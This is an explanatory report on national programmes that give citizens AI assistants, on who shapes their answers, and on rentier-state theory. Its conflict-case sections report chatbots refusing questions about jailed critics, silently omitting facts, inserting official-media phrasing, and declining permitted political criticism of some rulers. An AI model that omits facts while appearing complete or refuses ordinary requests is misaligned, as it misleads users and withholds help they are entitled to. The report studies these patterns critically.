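# Whose values does a government-provided AI assistant serve?

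## What a government-provided assistant is, and who shapes it

A government-provided AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or agent that a state pays for, commissions or distributes to its population. People can use it for help with almost anything, including a cover letter, a rash, a tax form or a question about the last election. The best-known product of this kind is ChatGPT, which more than a billion people use, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Individuals first chose these products for themselves, but in 2026 governments started providing them to whole populations. Malta gives citizens who complete a course on AI a free year of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, under a programme announced in May (OpenAI, 2026). South Korea is due to open a free national service on 15 December, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister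 says* (2026). Citizens then use a system that a company built and their government chose, and on some questions the company, the government and the citizen would each prefer a different answer.

A chatbot that only explains or delivers public services falls outside the definition. Poland runs one inside mObywatel, the state's app for identity documents and official business. According to the OECD's *Virtual assistant in mObywatel* (2026), it answers only from official documentation and gives no opinions by design, which also saves public money that would be spent on answering general-knowledge questions. Ukraine's Diia.AI delivers services in the chat. According to the OECD's *Diia.AI* (2026), a user who asks it for an income certificate receives the certificate in a government account. Neither chatbot is meant to answer questions about a politician, a war or a trial. AI tools for civil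 servants also fall outside the definition, because their users are employees at work.

In practice, a programme can fit more than one category. South Korea's combines a general chatbot with an agent that helps people find and apply for public services (Koh, 2026, *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*). The programme fits the definition because the chatbot takes any question.

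### Four ways of providing one

The simplest way for a government to provide an assistant is to buy subscriptions to a foreign product, as Malta did. The state decides who gets access and for how long. OpenAI's announcement for Malta included a course, a subscription and an agency to distribute it, but no Maltese version of the model.

A state can also commission a localized version of a global model, which the supplier adapts to the country's language, law and norms. OpenAI (2025) offered this when it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments whose services include "customized ChatGPT to citizens". A pilot for students in Estonia builds in the local curriculum. The United Arab Emirates is a more delicate case. OpenAI has been working there with G42, an AI conglomerate whose chairman is also the country's national security adviser. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with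 Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reports that the version would accommodate local dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions. A single anonymous source who worked on it told him that the UAE hopes for a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI officials also said that the version was for the government's own use and that everybody else would still be offered the global ChatGPT, which makes it a borderline case of a government-provided assistant, though the same method would work for a whole population.

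South Korea took a third route by funding domestic suppliers. The government sets the conditions of a tender, and companies build the service. *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the conditions include a requirement of 50% domestic models.

Finally, a state can own the model. According to MENA Tech's *Humain Launches the First Saudi-Built Chatbot with Arabic and English Support*, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain, whose chatbot runs on the company's own model, ALLAM. The project began at the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority, which is also a technology regulator. Gizmodo treats it as certain that the chatbot will comply with official censorship requests. This may well be right, but it is inferred from the chatbot's ownership and the country's record on speech rather than from tests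 of its answers.

The state's influence over the system increases roughly in this order, from a subscription to a model of its own. But a government that has bought nothing can still impose legal requirements on a foreign supplier. Albergotti reports that OpenAI plans to adapt even the global ChatGPT to local laws and to tell users when a restriction applies.

### How an assistant is made

Developers begin by training a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of text, on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web. Most of what the model can state about the world comes from this step. The result continues a text well but makes a poor assistant, so the developers go on to post-training: they show the model examples of good answers, have people or other models rate its attempts, and adjust it towards the ones that rate highly. This sets its manner, its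 refusals and a good part of what users take for its opinions. The operator, whoever runs the finished service, then writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation and that users usually cannot see. Separate software filters check questions and answers, and block or replace those that break a rule. Many assistants also search the web, and the pages they find shape the reply too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) lists the choice of training data, the training itself, the prompt and the filters as levels at which a provider can restrict the output. These levels differ greatly in cost. According to Albergotti, OpenAI relies on post-training because retraining a model for each country would cost too much.

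### What the state, the supplier and the user want

States give several reasons for paying. South Korea wants to rely less on foreign services and narrow the digital divide. Its president, Lee Jae-myung, also told his cabinet that "our data should be managed by us, utilised by us," and suggested a "data dividend" for people who share records of how they use AI. Malta's economy minister spoke of confidence and skills. L'Orient Today quotes Humain's chief executive on technology that takes root in "our values". None of these statements covers how an assistant should answer questions about the government itself. A government with firm wishes about those answers has little reason to publish them, which is why the Emirati report matters despite its thin sourcing.

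The supplier wants customers, including governments, and a good reputation in its other markets. OpenAI compares its product to electricity, a utility that every country will need. It also states in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. These two aims conflict if a large customer asks for a bias. Investment can also tie the supplier more closely to a customer. For example, MGX, an Emirati investment company that G42 backs, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025.

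People mostly use AI assistants to get help. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations and found that nearly 80% involved practical guidance, seeking information or writing. These were still the three most common uses in OpenAI's 2026 figures.

### Conflict cases

The citizen, the supplier and the state agree on most of this. A citizen who asks for help with a letter to a landlord wants a good letter, the supplier wants a satisfied user, and the state wants a programme that people find useful. The answer would be much the same whoever had the final say, so a citizen could use the assistant daily for a year and learn nothing about whose values it serves. Only a conflict case, a question on which the state, the supplier and the user want different answers, can settle that.

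*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common such questions are. Zu had two language models classify the user's side of 4.3 million conversations from three public collections, and 3.9% of them had political content. The definition was broad enough to include a question about how a benefit works. In 64.7% of the political messages, users asked for information or explanation, while in 9.4% they voiced an opinion or argued a point. No government would object to most of these, so conflict cases are probably even rarer. However, some conflict cases, such as a question about religion or sexuality, may not be political by Zu's definition.

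The figure probably underrepresents people who are afraid of the authorities, because the people in these collections had agreed to the release of their conversations, accepted a public test site's terms or published the conversations themselves. Even so, in the one collection that records location, the political share was higher in authoritarian countries (4.0%) than in free ones (3.1%).

Although politics comes up in only a small share of conversations, a person who starts ten conversations a week would bring it up about twenty times a year at Zu's average rate. Conflict cases also include requests that don't look like questions about politics, such as help with a letter calling neighbours to a demonstration. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that Chinese-developed models refused requests to mobilize people more often than requests that merely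 expressed a view, even when the planned event was peaceful and supported the government. A state can therefore want something more specific than praise from an assistant, such as refusal to help people organize.

### An example: the jailed critic

Suppose a journalist reported on deaths in a state hospital, and a court sentenced her to four years in prison for spreading false information. A citizen asks the government-provided assistant whether the journalist was treated fairly.

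The government that prosecuted her would like the citizen to read that she broke the law and that an independent court convicted her. Failing that, it would prefer silence. (A government with no stake in the case might accept any accurate account, though it could still object to a chatbot pronouncing on a trial under appeal.)

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) commits the company, as a supplier, to letting localization affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts". If a law forces it to leave something out, the company promises to tell the user in the same answer what type of information is missing and why. Under this policy, an answer about a court case would set out the charge, the evidence, the court's reasons and the objections to them, and would probably leave the reader to judge whether the case was fair. A supplier worried about its contract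 might prefer the assistant to decline to answer.

The citizen presumably wants to know what happened and to get help judging it. A supporter of the government may hope for reassurance, but also needs to know the evidence to judge the case.

Four outcomes are possible.

| Outcome | What the citizen reads | What the citizen can tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | The charge, the evidence, the court's reasons, the objections of her lawyers and of press-freedom groups | What the dispute is about, with enough detail to check |
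| Open refusal | A notice that the assistant cannot discuss the topic | That something is missing, but not what |
| Omission | Her career, the charge and the sentence, without the closed hearing or the objections | Nothing amiss, since the answer looks complete |
| Official line | An independent court convicted her, in accordance with the law, of spreading falsehoods | The government's view, with no sign that anyone disputes it |

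Tests that asked about real critics have produced all of these except a clear-cut omission, which is harder to establish. Meduza's *'Certain topics are temporarily restricted'* (2025) reports that in January 2025 journalists asked three chatbots how the Russian opposition politician Alexey Navalny had died in prison. After being given the date of death, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek gave both the prison service's version and the accusations against the Russian authorities. Russia's GigaChat declined to answer and suggested trying again in an hour. YandexGPT, also Russian, referred the user to its maker's search engine, which amounts to a refusal. Meduza calls the test unscientific, and the models have changed since.

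DeepSeek was far less forthcoming about China's own prisoners. For Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI*, testers asked it twice why Zhang Zhan, a journalist who had documented the Covid-19 outbreak in Wuhan, was in prison. Both times it gave nearly the same answer, which praised China's "independent judiciary", warned of disinformation and never mentioned her name. DeepSeek and two other Chinese chatbots gave no information about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel laureate who died in detention. When the testers asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates, several names appeared on the screen, but the whole answer vanished as soon as the letters "Liu" came up. A filter appears to have removed the answer after the model had begun writing it. Noels and colleagues similarly attribute error messages and identical stock refusals to filters, and refusals in varying words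 to post-training. All these chatbots are company products that people choose to use, so the tests show what can happen to the citizen's question, but not how often it would happen in a national programme.

A researcher must decide what a complete answer would contain before proving that something was omitted. Noels and colleagues collected descriptions of political figures from 14 models, treated a point as expected if a large enough share of the models mentioned it, and counted the models that left it out. This method cannot detect a gap that most models share. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, instead compared the model's reasoning with its final answers. It found few outright refusals, but on sensitive subjects, points were missing from the answers and phrases from official media appeared in their place. Readers may find this harder to notice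 than a refusal. Even refusals leave little public trace. Liu and colleagues point out that only the user who receives a refusal sees it, whereas outsiders can find and count deleted posts on a social network.

The outcome also does not show whose preference produced it. The Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for political criticism as a user in Australia. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, agreed to write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one against Thailand's king or Saudi Arabia's crown prince. Across the ten models, criticism came more readily for countries that permit it than for countries that punish it, although no Thai or Saudi official had commissioned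 these products for the Australian public. The Board could not determine the cause, but suggested slanted training data or the companies' own weighing of legal risk. If an assistant refuses to answer a citizen's question about the jailed journalist, the cause could be a ministry's demand, a supplier's caution or slanted training data, and the wording might be identical in all three cases.

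## National programmes: who pays, who gets access and on what terms

Two programmes come close to covering a whole population. Malta gives a one-year subscription to each person who finishes a short course on AI. South Korea gives computing power to three groups of companies, which must offer everyone a free assistant in return. Malta's programme has been running since May 2026. South Korea's services were still in final review on 2 December, when the science ministry confirmed that they would launch on 15 December, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

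| | Malta | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The government, for the first year | The state and the operators together |
| Known cost to the state | None published | 512 Nvidia B200 processors in 2026, part of the running costs from 2027 |
| Who can use it | Citizens and residents aged 14 or over | Everyone in the country |
| Terms for the user | Free after a course of about two hours | Basic functions free and without limits, with advertising or fees allowed on extras |
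| Supplier | OpenAI or Microsoft, as the user chooses | Consortia led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao |
| Model | The supplier's retail product | At least 50% qualifying Korean models |
| Duration | 12 months from activation | Programme runs through 2030 |
| Status in early December 2026 | Running | Launch planned for 15 December |

### What the state pays

The price of Malta's agreement with OpenAI is not public. In October 2026 Darren Carabott, an opposition MP, asked the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, to present a copy to parliament. Schembri refused because the document contained confidential and commercially sensitive information, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma' OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*, but he offered to let Carabott read it in confidence. In his reply, he did not disclose the agreement's value or either side's obligations.

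Two large sums have circulated instead, but neither is the price of the subscriptions. The first is €100 million in Malta's 2026 budget, which the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026) describes as an investment in digitalisation generally, including cybersecurity, blockchain and robotics. The subscriptions can therefore account for only part of it. The second is about $130 million, which The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026) calculated as the retail value of a year of ChatGPT Plus for every resident, at $20 a month each.

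Far fewer people than that have a subscription. Schembri told parliament in November that about 32,000 people had finished the course. Even if all of them had chosen ChatGPT Plus, their subscriptions would be worth about $7.7 million at the retail price, and The Next Web presumes that OpenAI gave a deep discount. (If Malta paid a lump sum for the whole population, the number of subscribers would matter less.)

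On these numbers, Malta is a tiny customer for OpenAI, so its spending gives it little power to demand different answers. It may be more valuable to the company as an example. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* describes OpenAI for Countries as selling a template, and George Osborne, who runs that programme, said at the launch that he hoped others would follow Malta. A showcase customer can ask for more than its spending alone would justify, but OpenAI also has a reason to avoid a scandal in Malta.

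For the first year, the South Korean state is providing 512 of Nvidia's B200 graphics processors, the chips on which the models run. 안 and 정 (2026) report in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작* that the top-rated of the three consortia receives 256 of them and the other two receive 128 each. The ministry kept the scores and the ranking secret at the applicants' request.

From 2027, the state will also pay part of the cost of providing the service nationwide, according to *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026). The operators must estimate demand themselves and contribute matching investment.

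Whether this is enough depends on how people use the service. *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026) estimates how many people 256 of the processors could serve. The estimate is based on tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model produces one at a time. In Nvidia's own benchmark, one B200 produces about 10,000 tokens a second with a medium-sized model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so 256 of them produce 2.56 million. If demand peaks at six times the daily average, the processors can run at only a sixth of their capacity on average, which comes to about 37 billion tokens a day. If each user asks four questions a day and gets 500 tokens in reply to each, the 256 processors could serve about 18.4 million people a day, and all 512 could serve about 37 million.

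That would be ample, since the government estimates that 23 million Koreans use generative AI. But SK Telecom's main model has 688 billion parameters, almost ten times as many as the one in the benchmark, and Nam warns that each processor could serve far fewer people with models of this size. Long conversations and agents that carry out tasks also use more tokens than four short questions. Since the operators are not allowed to ration the basic functions, a shortage would push them to use smaller, weaker models or spend more of their own money.

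Naver, which runs the country's largest mobile platform and has its own language model, considered applying but decided against it. It was reportedly concerned about the tight timetable and about having to use other companies' models, which would leave it with little return on its investment. The companies that did join may charge for specialised or advanced features or show advertisements in them, so advertisers may also have an interest in the service. The rules keep the basic chatbot free.

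### Who gets access

People in Malta log in to the *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)* course with their electronic identity and take it at their own pace, in Maltese or English. Maltese citizens living abroad can also take part. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's programme page lists three compulsory modules, on the fundamentals of AI, everyday life and learning. One aim of the course is to help people spot unreliable or misleading answers.

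*More than 29,000 register for 'AI għal Kulħadd' programme* (The Malta Independent, 2026) reports, from an earlier parliamentary answer by Schembri, that more than 29,000 people had started the course and 15,839 had finished it by early July. By November about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished, about 6% of Malta's population of 540,000. This is fast for a voluntary course, but OpenAI's headline, "ChatGPT Plus to all citizens", describes what was offered rather than how many people received it. Everyone else can still use the free version of ChatGPT, so the state is providing a better version of a service that people already had.

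South Korea plans to offer its assistant through services people already use. SK Telecom will offer it by phone call and text message as well as through an app, mainly to help older users. KT will build it into its television service and the Daum web portal, and Kakao will offer it through its messenger. The programme aims to reach at least 10 million monthly users (박, 2026, *SKT·카카오·KT, '모두의 AI' 개발 시동…1000만 MAU 목표*).

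The service will also handle official business. SK Telecom plans to issue 83 kinds of certificate, including copies of the resident register. The public-service agent that all three must offer is supposed to find benefits for people, check their eligibility and apply on their behalf. Someone might start using the assistant to get a certificate and later ask it about an election. Some people in South Korea will thus come across the chatbot because they need something from the state, whereas people in Malta take the course to get theirs.

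How many people keep using the national service depends partly on its quality. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told the cabinet on 1 December that the technology would be almost 90% as good as paid services from some foreign companies, AsiaOne reports. A day later, he described the services as on a par with those of global companies, according to The Korea Herald. Neither report mentions a test that supports these claims. Most Koreans who use generative AI already rely on products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so the national service has to attract those users or people who have never used generative AI.

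The schedule left little time for testing. An official conceded in July that it was tight, but said the companies were building a service on existing models and did not have to develop new ones. The original plan was for a trial version in September, but SK Telecom announced in August that its trial version would come in October.

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, offered free AI subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30 (The Star, *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM*, 2026). From 31 August, young people who complete set courses, on subjects such as AI safety and cloud computing, receive three months of a mainstream AI product, according to a Xinhua brief in 钛媒体 (*马来西亚拟推出"全民人工智能计划"*). In October, after an encouraging response, the government promised 100,000 more subscriptions (Abd. Halim, *100,000 lagi langganan AI percuma untuk anak muda*, 2026).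 Three months is long enough to form a habit, and users who want to keep the paid version will then have to pay for it themselves.

In February 2025, Estonia's education minister, Kristina Kallas, announced AI Leap, a programme to give 20,000 secondary-school students access to ChatGPT Edu from that September. Shah (2026), in *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program*, still described it as a pilot in June 2026. Greece has a similar arrangement with OpenAI for secondary schools, and Iceland has one with Anthropic for teachers. These programmes are a poor guide to what a government would want from an assistant for adults, because each serves one group for one purpose, and schools have their own reasons for restricting answers, such as their pupils' age.

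A much larger programme, reported in May 2025, would have given everyone in the United Arab Emirates free ChatGPT Plus, but it probably never existed. OpenAI had launched OpenAI for Countries that month, and its offer of customized ChatGPT for citizens may have made the story plausible. But the offer mentioned neither Plus nor free subscriptions, and OpenAI expected partner countries to invest in Stargate, its data-centre project. A year later OpenAI called the Maltese agreement a "world's first partnership" for bringing ChatGPT Plus to a country's citizens, which it could hardly have done if the Emirates had already received the same thing. Abu Dhabi has since signed an agreement with OpenAI, but the Malayalam-language newspaper Madhyamam (2026) says it covers government administration, investment, food security and education.

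### Which model answers

Malta lets users choose between ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft 365 Personal, which includes the Copilot assistant. OpenAI's announcement mentions only its own product. When the finance minister first presented the plan in his budget speech, he named ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as possible services, according to BusinessNow.mt. Both products now on offer are ordinary retail subscriptions from American companies, so a Maltese user who asks about a court case in Valletta should get much the same answer as a paying customer in Rome, even if the Maltese government dislikes it.

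In South Korea the government sets rules on which models its national AI programme uses. *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스* (안, 2026) reports a July briefing at which officials explained them. Korean models that meet the government's standard for independent development, for example because the developer trained them from scratch, must do at least 50% of the work. Korean models that other companies built must do at least 30%. Officials were considering measuring these shares by the number of tokens in the answers.

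The two quotas can overlap, so a company with no model of its own could meet both by taking half its output from another Korean developer. Even a company with a strong model of its own can use it for at most 70% of the output. Companies may use foreign models only for functions that Korean models handle badly, such as very hard reasoning or work with images and sound.

All three consortia therefore combine several models. SK Telecom mainly uses its own A.X K2, with others from Upstage, Motif Technologies and LG AI Research. KT uses its own Mi:dm K Pro 2.5 alongside models from Upstage and Motif, and Kakao combines its Kanana with LG's models. The government wanted the 30% rule to keep a variety of developers in business, but the rule also affects the answers users get. Each developer does its own post-training, so a question about a disputed trial may get a fuller answer from one model than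 from another, even within the same app. The quotas do not specify which Korean model should take such a question, so if one model tends to refuse, an operator could send political questions to it and still meet every quota.

Citizens also can't infer much about an assistant's answers from the fact that it was built domestically. A model trained from scratch in Korea doesn't inherit a foreign developer's post-training choices, and a government worried about dependence on foreign companies has good reason to want such a model. But the same government can influence the model's developer, which relies on the ministry's programme for some of its business.

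### Who can change the terms

Maltese subscribers have few rights. The MDIA describes the licence as personal and forbids holders to sell it or give it away. It also describes the licence as revocable but does not list the grounds for revoking it. The authority has no duty to renew or fund the subscription for another period. The first subscriptions will expire in spring 2027, and Emerging Europe notes that neither Schembri nor Osborne said at the launch what would happen after that. The government could pay again, or users could pay for themselves or return to the free version.

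The second year matters because by then people will be used to one product. Pierre-Carl Langlais, a co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, compared the arrangement to Amazon and Microsoft giving away cloud credits, which he described as "offering a ton of credits and then you're locked". Malta's choice between two suppliers weakens this objection a little, since the course does not depend on ChatGPT alone. Estonia's minister also began by talking to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, a government will find it harder to leave a supplier once tens of thousands of voters keep their work in its product and are used to it, so the government can less easily threaten to leave if it dislikes the assistant's answers.

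The supplier can change the product while the subscription runs. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has been adding advertising and personal finance tools to ChatGPT. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in reaching people who would never have bought a subscription but may pay for one when the free year ends. For most questions this works in the citizen's favour, because someone who gets useless or evasive answers is unlikely to pay $20 a month to continue.

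South Korea's operators answer to the ministry as well as to their users. An official told the July briefing that the government would judge performance more by users' experience than by benchmark scores, and that the number of users would probably be decisive in the end. He added that the government should consider replacing an operator with markedly few users after an annual review. If an assistant kept refusing ordinary questions, people would go back to ChatGPT and its operator could lose the contract, so this test protects users against clumsy censorship. It protects them much less against omissions, because users who do not notice an omission have no reason to leave. The ministry also provides the processors, pays part of the costs and conducts the review, so an operator might avoid offending it without being told to.

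The Korean ministry set out its conditions before it chose the companies, so they are open to discussion. The agreements it planned to sign with each consortium in September may contain further conditions. In Malta the rules for users are public but the agreement with OpenAI is not, so citizens cannot check whether it has a clause about answers on Maltese subjects. It may well have none, since both sides describe a standard subscription. Carabott could find out by accepting the minister's offer, but he would have to keep the answer confidential.

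## Free AI as a state benefit: what rentier-state theory predicts

Governments have long given people land, jobs and free services, and political scientists have studied what they get in return. Much of this work belongs to rentier-state theory, which is about states that live mainly on rent, meaning income they receive without taxing what their people produce. According to the theory, citizens demand less say in how they are ruled when their government doesn't need their taxes and gives them benefits. If the same applies to free AI, a national assistant could make people less likely to challenge their government, even if the assistant answered every question about that government fully and fairly.

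### From outside income to weaker demands

Economists in the early twentieth century used the term "rentier state" for European countries that lent money abroad. In 1970, Hossein Mahdavy, an economist who studied Iran, gave the term its present meaning of a state that receives substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments (Ross, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, 2001). Oil revenue is the standard example, but Egypt's income from the Suez Canal is also a rent, and foreign aid may be one.

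Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, narrowed this to four conditions. Rent must dominate the economy. A substantial part of it must come from abroad, because domestic rent depends on productive people who can pay it. Only a few people must produce it, while most distribute or spend it. The government must be its main recipient. The Arab oil states of the 1980s met all four conditions. Oil brought in more than 90% of their budget revenue and employed 2% to 3% of their workers. A country that lives on tourism does not qualify if most of its people work to earn that income, even though the money comes from foreigners.

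A government with enough money from abroad can leave its people almost untaxed, so its budget is little more than a spending plan. It distributes part of the money through jobs, land and cheap services. People who pay no tax have less reason to ask how the government spends its money, and people who receive benefits risk losing them if they oppose it. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes the result as an "authoritarian bargain", in which Arab governments provided welfare, jobs and security and their citizens stayed out of politics.

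Kuwait is one of Beblawi's main examples. In the early 1950s its ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, had the state buy land from notable families at prices far from its market value, which gave those families an interest in the new state. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates later copied the system. Kuwait also gave each citizen the right to buy shares in new public companies, and people who didn't want the shares sold that right. Some benefits created further rents. For example, foreign companies had to sell through local agents, so families could grow rich by representing General Motors or Mercedes.

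Beblawi thought this changed people's attitude to work as well as to politics. In what he called the "rentier mentality", income is a windfall that depends on a person's situation, such as citizenship, more than on effort or risk. He presented this as an assumption and did not test it.

Ross described three ways oil might hold back democracy. In the first, which he called the rentier effect, low taxes weaken demands for accountability, spending on patronage reduces dissent, and a rich government prevents the growth of independent groups. The second is repression, because oil pays for soldiers and police. The third is a failure of modernization, because a country can grow rich on oil without the education and specialized jobs that help people organize. A free assistant is most obviously relevant to the rentier effect.

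### What the evidence from oil shows

Ross tested the theory with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He gave each state a democracy score from 0 to 10 and estimated an equation of this form:

Democracy = a + b₁(oil) + b₂(minerals) + b₃(log income) + b₄(Muslim share) + b₅(OECD member) + b₆(democracy five years earlier) + year effects

Ross measured oil and minerals by their export value as a percentage of GDP and, as with income, used figures from five years before the democracy score. The coefficient on oil, b₁, was about −0.035, so fuel exports worth 45% of GDP, roughly Kuwait's level in 1995, are associated with a score about 1.5 points lower. Exports of food and other farm products, which bring in little rent and employ many people, had no such effect.

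The damage was greatest in poor countries. In the model, a country of 20 million people that starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year loses 0.93 points if its income was $800 per person, but 0.16 if it was $8,000.

Ross found less support for the idea that oil hinders democracy specifically through low taxes and high spending. When he added the share of government revenue that came from taxes on goods, services, incomes and profits, the oil coefficient shrank by 17%. Adding government consumption, his measure of spending, reduced it by 7%. Low taxes and high spending may therefore explain part of the link, but most of it remained. The effect of taxes also faded within two or three years, while the effect of spending lasted. Ross called these results suggestive. He also quoted John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, who argued that heavy taxation in the region had produced revolts but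 no pressure for democracy.

A larger problem was in one of Ross's footnotes. When he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country with its own past and so removes lasting differences in history or culture, oil no longer had a significant effect. Oil states might therefore have been undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pursued this objection in 2011 with data going back to 1800. Using fixed effects, they found no general tendency for oil or minerals to prevent democracy. They also examined 53 states that relied on natural resources and concluded that 45 had benefited politically or been unaffected.

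Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found no strong evidence that oil hindered democracy before the 1970s. But after 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and the effect of oil persisted with fixed effects. They also pointed out that Haber and Menaldo's 53 states had no comparison group. Most of these states became more democratic, but states without oil made much more progress.

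Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, the foreign companies known as the Seven Sisters took most of the rent from oil outside the West. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, and could spend the income as they liked. Lall reran the tests in 2017 with a different way of handling missing data and also found a negative effect of oil only after the nationalizations. Lall's finding matters because Ross was partly defending his own earlier result.

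There is now fairly strong evidence that government-controlled oil income helps authoritarian governments survive. Ross's review of the field, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), calls this evidence robust. But comparisons between countries cannot show that receiving benefits makes people less likely to oppose the government, because the same pattern would appear if governments spent the money on soldiers instead.

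Justin Gengler looked at individuals instead. He ran the first mass political survey of Bahraini citizens in 2009, according to Warner, who interviewed him. In his thesis, *Ethnic Conflict and Political Mobilization in Bahrain and the Arab Gulf* (Gengler, 2011), he calls Bahrain a "dysfunctional rentier state", one with plenty of resource income that still cannot buy some citizens' acquiescence. The Sunni ruling family governs a Shia majority long excluded from power. In his later book, *Group Conflict and Political Mobilization in Bahrain and the Arab Gulf* (Gengler, 2015), he argues that the state does not offer all citizens the same bargain. It distributes benefits according to group loyalty, and people who feel excluded as a group may not accept money as a substitute for power.

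Events in 2011 supported his view. That February the king ordered a grant of 1,000 dinars, about $2,650, for every Bahraini family. Days later, huge crowds called for the ruling family's removal. The uprising ended a month after it began, when neighbouring Gulf states sent in troops. The grant may have kept some people from protesting, but it did not satisfy the protesters.

Matthew Gray, a scholar of Gulf politics, proposed a different revision in 2011. In what he calls "late rentierism", Gulf governments remain undemocratic and still distribute oil income, but they respond more to public opinion, open their economies to the world and invest through state-owned businesses. This describes the Gulf's AI companies better than the older theory. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain both to build an industry and to offer Saudis a chatbot.

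### Which programmes fit the theory

A free assistant in a Gulf monarchy would fit the theory well. Oil income that few citizens helped to produce would pay for the assistant, and the government would decide who got it. Some people dispute that these are still rentier states, including the Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla, who calls the Gulf economies "post-rentier". But a paper from the Belfer Center (2026) describes a productive economy in the Middle East as a distant dream and observes that the region keeps finding new sources of rent.

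G42 may be a successor to the sales agents Beblawi described. Its work with OpenAI in Abu Dhabi gives a well-connected local company a part in a foreign supplier's business, much as the import laws did for the families who sold cars. G42 has its own technology and capital, so it is more than an agent. But its position still gives it a reason to please both the ruler and the supplier, though not necessarily the user.

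South Korea does not fit the rentier model, because its government taxes income that its people and companies produce and spends some of the revenue on processors. The theory predicts that taxpayers will ask what they are getting for their money, and South Koreans can do so through elections. The programme might still make the government popular, as a new railway might, but support that voters can withdraw is different from the political acquiescence that rentier-state theorists describe.

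Malta doesn't fit either, since its government also relies largely on taxes. Darren Carabott's request to see the agreement with OpenAI is the sort of demand for accountability that the theory associates with taxation, though the minister refused to publish the agreement. The compulsory course also weakens the comparison with a windfall, because people have to study, if only for two hours, to get a year of ChatGPT Plus.

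The supplier's discount is a less obvious source of rent. Suppose OpenAI charges Malta $60 a year for a subscription that sells for $240. The other $180 is a benefit from abroad that no Maltese taxpayer funded and hardly any Maltese worker produced. If all 32,000 people who had finished the course by November chose ChatGPT Plus, the discount would come to about $5.8 million a year. (The $60 is an invented figure, because the real price is secret.)

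Oil income was politically useful because governments could spend it, but Malta can't use OpenAI's discount to hire police officers or raise pensions. OpenAI decides how large the discount is, what it buys and whether to offer it again, so it is more like foreign aid that a country must spend on the donor's goods. If Maltese users start paying $20 a month when their free year ends, Malta will instead be sending money to an American company, much as oil importers pay foreign producers.

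### How much acquiescence $240 could buy

A year of ChatGPT Plus costs $240 at list price, a small benefit for each recipient. For a country of 575,000 people, slightly more than Malta's population, the total would be $138 million, which is a lot for one software contract.

Gulf states have given their citizens benefits worth far more than an AI subscription. In January 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Kuwait's emir granted every citizen 1,000 dinars, then about $3,500, along with more than a year of free basic foods. The cash alone would pay for over 14 years of ChatGPT Plus. Government jobs are worth even more. A salary of $2,000 a month would cover a hundred subscriptions, and Beblawi wrote that nearly every Kuwaiti or Saudi who wanted a government job could expect to get one. Citizens also received free or very cheap education and health care.

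The $240 looks more substantial next to the threshold Andersen and Ross use for a significant oil producer, which is oil and gas worth at least $100 per person a year in 2007 dollars. After 1980, countries below even that modest threshold became democratic at a higher rate than those above it. But the threshold measures the value of all the oil and gas a country produces, part of which may pay for an army and a police force as well as benefits. The gap was also much wider at a threshold of $500, with countries below it becoming democratic at five times the rate of those above it.

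The list price probably overstates what a subscription is worth to most people, because they could use the free version. Someone who would never have paid $20 a month presumably values the difference between the two versions at less than $20. A self-employed translator who uses the paid version all day may value it at much more, but she could buy it herself.

The state can exert less pressure by threatening to take the assistant away if people can buy a replacement. A Maltese subscriber who loses her licence can replace it for $20 a month, so the threat would keep hardly anyone away from a demonstration. This limit disappears if the state blocks the alternatives, or if the assistant does things that no private product can. A South Korean who relied on the public-service agent for a disability payment would lose much more than a chatbot if access ended, unless the old offices and websites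 still worked.

Free AI alone is unlikely to keep citizens from opposing their government. Bahrain gave each family a grant worth 11 years of ChatGPT Plus, and this did not prevent an uprising. A government that hoped to calm its critics with free AI would need something besides the subscription's cash value, most obviously the content of the AI's answers.

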